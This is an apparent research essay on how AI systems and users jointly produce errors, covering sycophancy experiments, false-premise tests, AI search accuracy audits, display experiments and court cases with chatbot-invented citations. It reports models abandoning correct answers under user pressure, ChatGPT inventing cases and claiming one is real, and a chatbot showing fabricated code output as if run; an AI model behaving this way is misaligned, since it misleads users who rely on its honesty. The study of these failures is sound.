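Answers to the oppositely worded questions agreed 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice in identical words, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Opposite wording therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement to the 24 that occurred anyway. Some of those four points may reflect ordinary sensitivity to wording, since the baseline repeated the question exactly instead of rewording it neutrally. The measure also does not show whether answers moved in the direction the question suggested.

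The effect was larger when the simulated patient kept pushing. In four-turn conversations, the patient mentioned a friend's experience, asked for confirmation, and then thanked the model for its supposed recommendation. Agreement was 70.7% when the two patients pushed in opposite directions and 78.4% when both pushed the same way. Models were no more susceptible when patients used plain language than when they used technical language.

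*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when users assert something false. The researchers paired 500 medical questions with false claims, which a doctor had checked. They varied who the user claimed to be, what evidence the user cited, when the user made the claim and whether the model had the verified answer. They ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, with ten repetitions. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or abandoned a correct answer for it.

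| Evidence for the false claim | Claim included in first question | Claim made after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and expert consensus | 3.08% | 5.67% |

On average, invented sources made models more likely to give in at first, but less likely once they had answered correctly. This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning evaluating the sources when these challenged an earlier answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, however, one invented article raised the rate of giving in after a correct answer from 7.91% to 12.55%.

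The odds that a model would abandon a correct answer were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be doctors as for laypeople. In the experiment described earlier, Seo and colleagues found that claimed expertise made little difference, so its effect may depend on the subject or on how the user asserts it. Giving the models the verified answer reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The reduction was especially small after a challenge, when the rate fell only from 7.80% to 6.30%.

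### How accurate AI Overviews are now

Most searches contain no false premise, and AI Overviews usually answer simple factual ones correctly. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 searches that the start-up Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not confirm also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

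Two other audits reached different results on how well the sources support the answers. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. Most of these were missing from the pages, and only 2.7% of all claims contradicted a source. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that sources supported 56.7% of cited statements, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Part of the difference must come from the questions, since half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport, while the health questions were long and often complicated. The two teams also used different automated checkers.

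In the health study, the accuracy of an AI Overview, judged by doctors' criteria, was unrelated to whether its sources supported it, and AI Overviews with no sources scored about as well as the rest. Links are therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews contained at least one. The results were better for emergencies, where 94.9% recommended care with appropriate urgency.

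### Testing false premises

Some recent models are much better than others at rejecting nonsense. *BullshitBench v2*, a public test by petergpt, contains 100 questions with nonsensical premises in fields such as law, medicine and physics. In May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly challenged 34 of the premises, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than those of any other company. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company had accepted such premises at least half the time until late 2025. Differences this large between models of the same period suggest that whether a model accepts a false premise depends heavily on how its developer trains it, and that language models don't inevitably accept them.

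Models still have difficulty with more plausible falsehoods. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) worded each of about 13,000 claims in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim. They tested models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% when the user demanded an article. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2–11%, but it also made the models more decisive, so they hedged their wrong answers less.

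A model that challenged every premise would get full marks on a test made up entirely of false ones. Wang and colleagues found that, across four sets of questions, the methods that caught more false premises also tended to reject more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked premises about cancer using web search, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones. If 13 of 100 questions contained a false premise, and each question had one premise, a system with these rates would catch about 12 of the 13 false premises and wrongly dispute about 60 of the 87 true ones.

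On simpler facts, the same model accepted 76% of the true premises. If 13% of questions contain a false premise, it would still wrongly dispute about 21 true premises in every 100 questions. When Wang and colleagues weighted the scores by how often false premises occur, asking the model the question with no special checking worked best overall. They caution that the 13% figure comes from general conversations, and that false premises may be more common in medicine or law.

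### Does the user get what they asked for?

One could argue that a user who asks a loaded question gets what they asked for, since a person who types "meaning" after a phrase has requested a meaning. This defence is reasonable in some cases. Someone who demands an article in favour of a claim may want a one-sided article, and some of the failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues count are responses to such requests.

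In most cases, though, the objection assumes that users know their questions are loaded. When Leung and Urminsky asked people why they had chosen their search terms, only 5–11% said they wanted to confirm a belief, and the effects remained when the researchers excluded those people. People may not report their motives accurately, but participants also rated balanced answers as no less useful, which would be odd if they had wanted confirmation. Someone who asks which antibiotic clears up flu fastest wants to get better, and naming an antibiotic will not help them.

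Still, a model need not dispute every premise it cannot confirm. The fact-checking methods that Wang and colleagues tested failed largely because they treated unconfirmed premises as false. The AI Overview for the badger saying could have explained that Google had found no record of the phrase, then guessed at its meaning. That would have suited both the people who were joking and anyone who half-remembered the phrase, and the information was already on the page.

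## Experiments on how answers are displayed

Researchers measure how much a display choice matters by showing people the same answer in different displays and recording whether they accept it. One example of a display choice is Google's placement of AI Overviews at the top of the results page.

Experiments need to count how often people reject wrong answers separately from how often they reject right ones. A display that makes people reject more wrong answers does not necessarily help them, because it may have made them more suspicious of every answer. Experimenters therefore usually make the AI wrong about half the time, which gives them plenty of answers of both kinds. Current chatbots are right much more often than that on most questions, which greatly affects whether a warning is worth having.

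The experiments below used answers from 2023 and 2024 systems, such as Microsoft's Copilot and GPT-4o mini, so none of the effects has been shown here with a current system. Where studies using different models agree, the effect probably depends more on readers than on the model, and is more likely to occur with current systems too.

### Length and explanations

People tend to think longer answers are more reliable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. In their experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. The long answers typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

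Participants were more confident in the long answers than in the short ones, and least confident in the briefest. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with the long answers and 0.57 with the briefest. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

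Explanation length affected people's confidence across three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini), but the results do not include separate figures for how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of fluency, since a longer explanation contains more claims. Isolating it would require comparing two versions with the same facts and length, one smoothly written and one clumsy.

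*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people accepted an AI assistant's answers. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, participants saw one reply from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the reply included an explanation and whether it included three source links. The last column below averages participants' accuracy when the reply was right and when it was wrong.

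| Reply contained | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

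Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. This is the best-replicated effect in this section. As Kim and colleagues note, many earlier experiments found it with older kinds of AI, and at least one other found it with explanations written by language models.

Explanations increase overreliance, but a provider that removed them could easily leave its users worse informed. When answers had no links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by less than 5. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have scored about 63% with answers alone and 72% with explanations.

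### Source links and contradictions

Links had a more selective effect, lowering acceptance of wrong answers and slightly raising acceptance of right ones, with or without an explanation.

I expect a smaller benefit in ordinary use, though. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, whereas the audits of AI Overviews described earlier found that cited pages often fail to support the answer. Each participant also saw some replies with links and some without, so a missing link stood out. In their comments, 29 participants said they had rejected answers because there were no sources. When every answer has links, readers can't use the presence of links to judge which answers to trust.

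Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link either. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still usually answered incorrectly, but they were right more often (37.0% of the time) than people who had links and didn't open them (24.2%). Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect who chooses to check.

Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Participants accepted wrong answers with contradictions like this 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

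The evidence on contradictions is more limited than the evidence on explanations. Contradictions arose naturally in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, and those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. A smaller study that Kim and colleagues cite, with 16 people per condition, had results in the same direction. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This seems worth trying because readers would not need outside knowledge to see the problem.

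### Expressing uncertainty

A chatbot's answers can also include expressions of doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment from September 2023 in which 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. They could use any resources. Some also saw answers from Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two groups of these participants, the researchers added an expression of doubt to a randomly chosen half of the answers.

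| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Half began like "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Half began like "It's unclear, but…" | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% |

The first-person wording raised people's overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal wording raised it to 67.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. People who saw no AI answers did best, at 74.2%, although this partly reflects how bad the AI was.

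Randomly placed doubt carried no information about which answers were wrong, but it probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others. A disadvantage for the provider was that people in this group were less willing to use the system in future, rating their willingness 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no doubt.

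People who can't check an answer gain less from knowing that it is doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot that sounded unsure only when its internal probability was low, by selecting the cases from their experiment where the wording happened to match that probability. Participants in those cases were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They had little knowledge to fall back on, so when they doubted one of the four options, they had little basis for choosing among the other three. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

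More detailed displays of uncertainty have not done better so far. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates eight medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model had generated with less certainty. Participants could open links or search the web.

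| Display | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the differences in overall accuracy was significant. Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI significantly more often overall, and the increase was roughly the same whether the AI was right or wrong. The diagram did not change how often people agreed, but it made them check less. People who saw it opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty information. One participant explained that the tool already seemed to "summarize all key information".

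This is a reason not to assume that more information makes people more careful. The level of detail may not have caused the differences, however, because each display also had its own visual design and method of estimating uncertainty. The estimates may also have been poor, and displaying poor estimates can't help people doubt the right things. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, and they note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

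In experiments with several models, a sentence expressing doubt made people less confident in an answer. Of these experiments, only *I'm Not Sure, But…* found that expressing uncertainty made people's final answers more accurate.

### When a warning lowers accuracy

A warning can reduce overreliance and still leave people with more wrong answers, as the impersonal wording in *I’m Not Sure, But…* did. The table compares accuracy on answers with and without that wording, within the group that saw both.

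| | No doubt expressed | Doubt expressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 points |
| AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 points |

The warning seems to help, since the gain is larger than the loss. But the total depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right half the time, as in the experiment, accuracy rises from 63.8% to about 65.6%. If it is right 90% of the time, the calculation is:

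- Without the warning: 0.9 × 94.8 + 0.1 × 32.8 = 88.6%
- With the warning: 0.9 × 83.1 + 0.1 × 48.0 = 79.6%

The same warning now costs nine points. The break-even point is where the loss on right answers equals the gain on wrong ones. Writing *p* for the share of answers that are right, this is where 11.7*p* = 15.2(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 57%. (For the first-person wording, which did less damage to right answers, it is roughly 70%.)

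The warning's effect on people's accuracy depends on how accurate the flagged answers are, not on how accurate the chatbot is overall. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a system puts the warning on 70 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones. People would answer about 11 more questions correctly where the chatbot was wrong and about 6 fewer where it was right, for a small net gain. If the system instead flagged 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones, people would gain about 9 correct answers and lose about 11. A warning system can therefore flag most errors and still slightly lower people's accuracy.

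These figures are rough because the rates come from an exploratory analysis of one experiment, and people might react more strongly to a rare warning than to one on half of all answers. Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, putting a warning on every answer would make people reject about seven right answers for each wrong one they avoided. That could be reasonable if the wrong answer might kill someone and the right one only saves a phone call, but not for most everyday questions.

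Warnings on every answer do more harm as models improve, because a larger share of the answers that people doubt are right. So I would not use an experiment in which half the answers were wrong to argue for such warnings on a current chatbot.

### Standing disclaimers

Most chatbots nevertheless show a permanent line saying that they can make mistakes, which in the example amounts to a warning on every answer. If people took it as a reason to reject answers, it would probably lower their accuracy, and if they ignored it, it would have no effect. It helps only if it leads people to check answers, but it doesn't indicate what to check. Because the warning never changes, it cannot provide what Lee and See call resolution.

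There is some evidence that disclaimers can reduce excessive trust in a model, but they are not always enough. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations had this effect. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which beginning programmers assumed that generated code was correct even after being told that it might contain bugs.

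Whether people notice a permanent disclaimer is a separate question, and these results do not settle it. An experimenter can make sure that participants see a message, but someone at home sees the same small print on every visit and has little reason to keep reading it. Bad experiences may be more memorable. Several of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants said that they checked because a chatbot had given them wrong answers before, or because a link in the answer did not work. (How much legal protection a disclaimer gives the provider is a matter for a later section.)

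### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates ChatGPT. In it, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

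These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings would tend to drop the most effective ones. The designs mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking.

It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. Most adults can form some opinion about which ingredient in a meal is high in carbohydrates, so making them think first gives them something to compare with the suggestion. But people usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did worse when they overrode the model, which suggests that reflection may achieve little without knowledge or a way to check.

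More recent experiments on chatbots support that caution, although they test gentler measures. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues in which seeing the steps of a model's decision process made people more critical but also overloaded them, and did not improve their joint performance with the AI. The diagram of reasoning steps in Villavicencio and colleagues' own experiment also invited closer thought, but people who saw it checked less.

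Checking sources seems to improve accuracy, but it takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source were right 60.1% of the time and spent 2.11 minutes on the question, while those who had sources but did not open them were right 49.2% of the time and spent 1.08 minutes. Doubling the time spent on every question is a lot to ask of users, so checking makes more sense when a mistake would be serious or there is a specific reason to doubt the answer.

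One easy exercise from the last section doesn't require people to know the topic. Leung and Urminsky asked people to imagine having searched for the opposite term, and they could see that their results might have been different without knowing anything about caffeine. I think researchers should test a similar prompt in a chatbot and also measure how often people accept right answers.

### What a chat window hides

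The displays described so far add something to an answer. An ordinary chat window also leaves out facts that a user needs to judge the answer.

Asking a model the same question again might produce a different answer, as it sometimes did in Yun and colleagues' test of medical questions. A user who asks once sees a single reply and no sign that another might differ. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people rely less on a system when they see its responses disagree, so showing a second answer might help when the two conflict.

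Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that nine of them took its explanations as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. But a model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it produced the answer, and users can't tell from the chat window whether it has done so.

The window may also fail to show what the tool can do. O'Brien and colleagues looked for users' mistaken assumptions about the chatbot's abilities in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a text-only page, where the chatbot could not open links, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations. The researchers used language models to pick out likely cases from 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, then read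 them and found 450 in which the user seemed to expect an ability the chatbot lacked.

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | Contained an explicit refusal | Users who did it again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a link or use the internet | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Work like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Produce a picture, plot or sound | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

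Overall, only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal such as "I cannot". In others, the chatbot pretended to do what the user asked. When one user asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389, the chatbot wrote a program and displayed made-up output without running it. The output included two numbers that were not on the user's list. The user reasonably took the block labelled as output to be real, and the page did not indicate that code could not run there. The error was co-produced even though the user's question contained no false statement, only a mistaken assumption about the tool.

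The last column suggests that people learn from failures they can see. A missing picture is obvious, and nobody in the sample asked for one in a second conversation. A made-up summary of a web page looks much like a real one, so the user can keep pasting in links. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who didn't get their picture may instead have gone to a different service. They also identified users by internet address, which is imprecise.

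The logs record what people asked for but not what they believed, and some users probably made requests without expecting them to work. Few users repeated a prompt, so the researchers also could not tell whether people were surprised when a second try gave a different answer. The count of 450 conversations is a minimum because the screening will have missed some cases.

Many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so some of these assumptions would now be correct. Users can still be wrong about what a chatbot can do, because these abilities vary between products, subscriptions and settings while the chat box looks much the same. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts uncertainty about what a model can do among the problems that remain even as models improve.

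O'Brien and colleagues suggest showing the available tools outside the conversation, for example with icons, and making it especially clear when a commonly expected tool is missing. They did not test this. Still, unlike a general warning about mistakes, a "cannot run code" label gives users a reason to doubt the supposed output of a program without making them doubt everything else.

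## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers have a duty to check a chatbot's work before they use it in court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court promises that they have made a reasonable inquiry and found that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing. Courts still keep receiving filings that cite cases a chatbot made up.

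### Mata v. Avianca

Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes the first well-known example. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. He normally practised in state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. So he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine".

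Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy" ("tolled" means paused). The reply supported this position but cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support" and to show him "specific holdings in federal cases" and "more cases". ChatGPT responded with summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

Schwartz's requests resembled the false-premise questions in AI search because they assumed that supporting cases existed. But lawyers have good reason to ask for one side of an argument, and a research assistant could have answered them by reporting that no such cases existed. His mistake was to treat the reply as the result of a search.

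His colleague Peter LoDuca, who could practise in that court, signed the brief after reviewing its style but reading none of the cases. They filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. In April the court ordered LoDuca to supply copies, and he submitted excerpts that had come from ChatGPT. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim about one man's death and turned into another man's claim about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had been unable to find the full decision, but he did not tell the court. Schwartz first admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT on 25 May, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.

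Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. In his first affidavit, Schwartz suggested that this answer had reassured him before the firm filed the brief or the excerpts. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after the judge's order in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. The exchange is good evidence that a chatbot may say its own inventions are real, but if Schwartz's later account is correct, it cannot have caused the filing.

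Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly, so much of the penalty was for their conduct after they had reason to doubt the cases. The original brief is a clearer example of a jointly produced error than the April excerpts, because Schwartz probably still believed the cases were real when he wrote it.

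### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It omits inventions that nobody noticed. The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

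Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of them (59%), and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Of the lawyer entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money. These sums include orders to pay an opponent's legal fees. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Some entries record only a warning.

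The number of new cases may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, although he may still add more for recent months. He told Robert that the decline was largely due to better models and tools, and that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, so the counts cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

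### Five lawyers and no check

In a Kansas patent case, five lawyers signed a brief full of false citations that none of them had checked. Lexos Media had sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the appearance of a cursor. Lexos's technical expert had left out part of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony. Sandeep Seth, one of Lexos's lawyers, used ChatGPT to find cases for the response while his mother and aunt were dying.

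Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026) includes Seth's prompts. In the first, he described the facts and asked for an argument against excluding the expert. In the second, he asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and "write an order that denies the motion to strike". He thought this would help it find the most relevant cases, but the prompt also specified the outcome.

The answers strongly favored Lexos. According to one invented quotation, courts should not exclude an expert's testimony simply because the expert applied an incorrect definition. In the real decision cited as its source, the appeals court upheld the exclusion of testimony partly for that reason.

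| Lawyer | What he did before the filing | Whom he relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, co-counsel | Wrote the brief and added ChatGPT's citations | Himself (he may have thought he had already checked) |
| Joe, lead lawyer | Did not look at it | Seth |
| Kula, senior lawyer at Joe's firm | Did not look at it, and was abroad on holiday | Seth |
| Doell, junior lawyer at Joe's firm | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | Seth |
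| Cooper, local lawyer in Kansas | Read it on the day it was due | Seth and Doell |

The extra signatures made the brief look more thoroughly checked than it was. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held that no signer could delegate the duty to check it. The court fined Seth $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear there. He had asked to take all the blame, but the court also fined Joe and Kula $3,000 each, and it fined Cooper as well. Doell had violated the rule too, but the court imposed no further penalty on him because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

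Joe's firm had already banned AI, but the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere. The court ordered Joe to introduce procedures for ensuring accurate citations, which would catch errors whatever their source.

### Why trained people fail to check

A citation in the correct format looks like the work of someone who has read the case. Cooper had once noticed an incomplete citation in a draft and corrected it, but said that in this brief "none of the quotes or citations drew my attention". Incomplete citations are a useful sign of careless human work, but they are much less useful with a model, which can write a complete citation whether or not the case exists. The one wholly invented case in the brief, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, had a real case number from the same court, taken from a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled.

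Checking also uses up some of the time the tool saved. Seth described ChatGPT as a "shortcut", and reading every case would have removed much of the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

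A third explanation is that a run of correct answers makes people less vigilant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

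Experience helped but fell far short of solving the problem. The experiment cannot show how much the ten correct suggestions mattered, because every radiologist saw them.

Other studies find automation bias among professionals, though the size of the effect varies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely.

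Some of this research may exaggerate how careless experts are at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, which included all four that found no bias. The mammogram experiment is an exception because its radiologists were doing a familiar task, although no patient depended on their answers.

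These studies tested clinicians and online workers. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion may have no quick way to find the right answer, but a lawyer who doubts a citation can look up the case, so the most important factor for lawyers is whether they think to check.

Schwartz and Seth were both using ChatGPT for the first time, so a run of correct answers from it cannot explain their mistakes. Their colleagues may have been relying on past good work, but it was a person's work rather than the chatbot's. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, and Doell was editing the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience. Neither knew that a chatbot had done the research, so they had no reason to adjust their trust in a colleague to account for ChatGPT's reliability.

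### Research tools made for lawyers

Some companies sell lawyers AI research tools that retrieve real legal documents before writing an answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tools may have improved since.

Retrieval makes it easier to cite a real case, but the model can still misstate what the court decided. Such errors are harder to spot than invented citations because a lawyer who looks up the case will find it.

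Products made for lawyers also appear in Charlotin's database. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each one. In one of these cases, *Farris*, a lawyer used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

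Marketing affects how much of the error is the user's fault. A lawyer who pays for a tool advertised as grounded in real case law has more reason to trust it than Schwartz had to trust a website he heard about from relatives and the press. If the advertising leads lawyers to check less, the vendor has contributed to the error. Researchers could test this effect by giving lawyers the same flawed answer under a legal publisher's name and under a general chatbot's name, then counting how many look up the cases.

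Trusting the vendor does not excuse a lawyer from looking up a cited case. It makes the mistake more understandable, which is a reason for a lighter penalty, but courts and opponents rely on the lawyer's signature whichever tool the lawyer used.

### Should the lawyer take all the blame?

There are good reasons to hold the lawyer fully responsible. The duty is clear, and the person who signs is the last one who can stop a false citation from reaching the court. Dividing the duty among several people would also encourage the assumptions that the five lawyers in Kansas made.

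Checking citations is often cheap, too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project for comparing AI output with court records. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a citation.

Some errors take more work to catch than others. The Kansas court listed eleven problems in the brief. Looking up the citations would have exposed two of them, an invented case and a wrong reference. Searching the named cases for the quotations would have exposed seven more. The other two involved real cases that did not support Lexos's claims, so someone would have had to read them. Most of the errors were therefore easy to catch, but a lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have missed nearly all of them.

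The evidence that sanctions deter lawyers is weaker. Vaquill counted 14 US entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, despite heavy publicity for *Mata* and later cases. AI use was also growing, so there might have been even more entries without sanctions. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But Charlotin credits the recent decline mainly to better technology, not fear of punishment.

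The researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" suggests a reason to be wary of blaming the lawyer alone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failed system takes the blame despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

This description does not fit the senior lawyers well, because they had full control over whether to sign the filings, even though they could not control what ChatGPT wrote. Schwartz had even searched for one of the cases and failed to find it.

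Elish's idea fits junior staff better, because firms can push blame down to them. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), two lawyers signed a filing with at least eight invented citations. One had only signed his name. The other fired a new lawyer in her office who had used AI, but did not explain why she had not read the cases herself. The new lawyer was also partly at fault, having used AI in at least two other cases. In an earlier Colorado case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer falsely blamed an intern. Holding every signer responsible, as the Kansas court did, makes it harder to shift blame this way.

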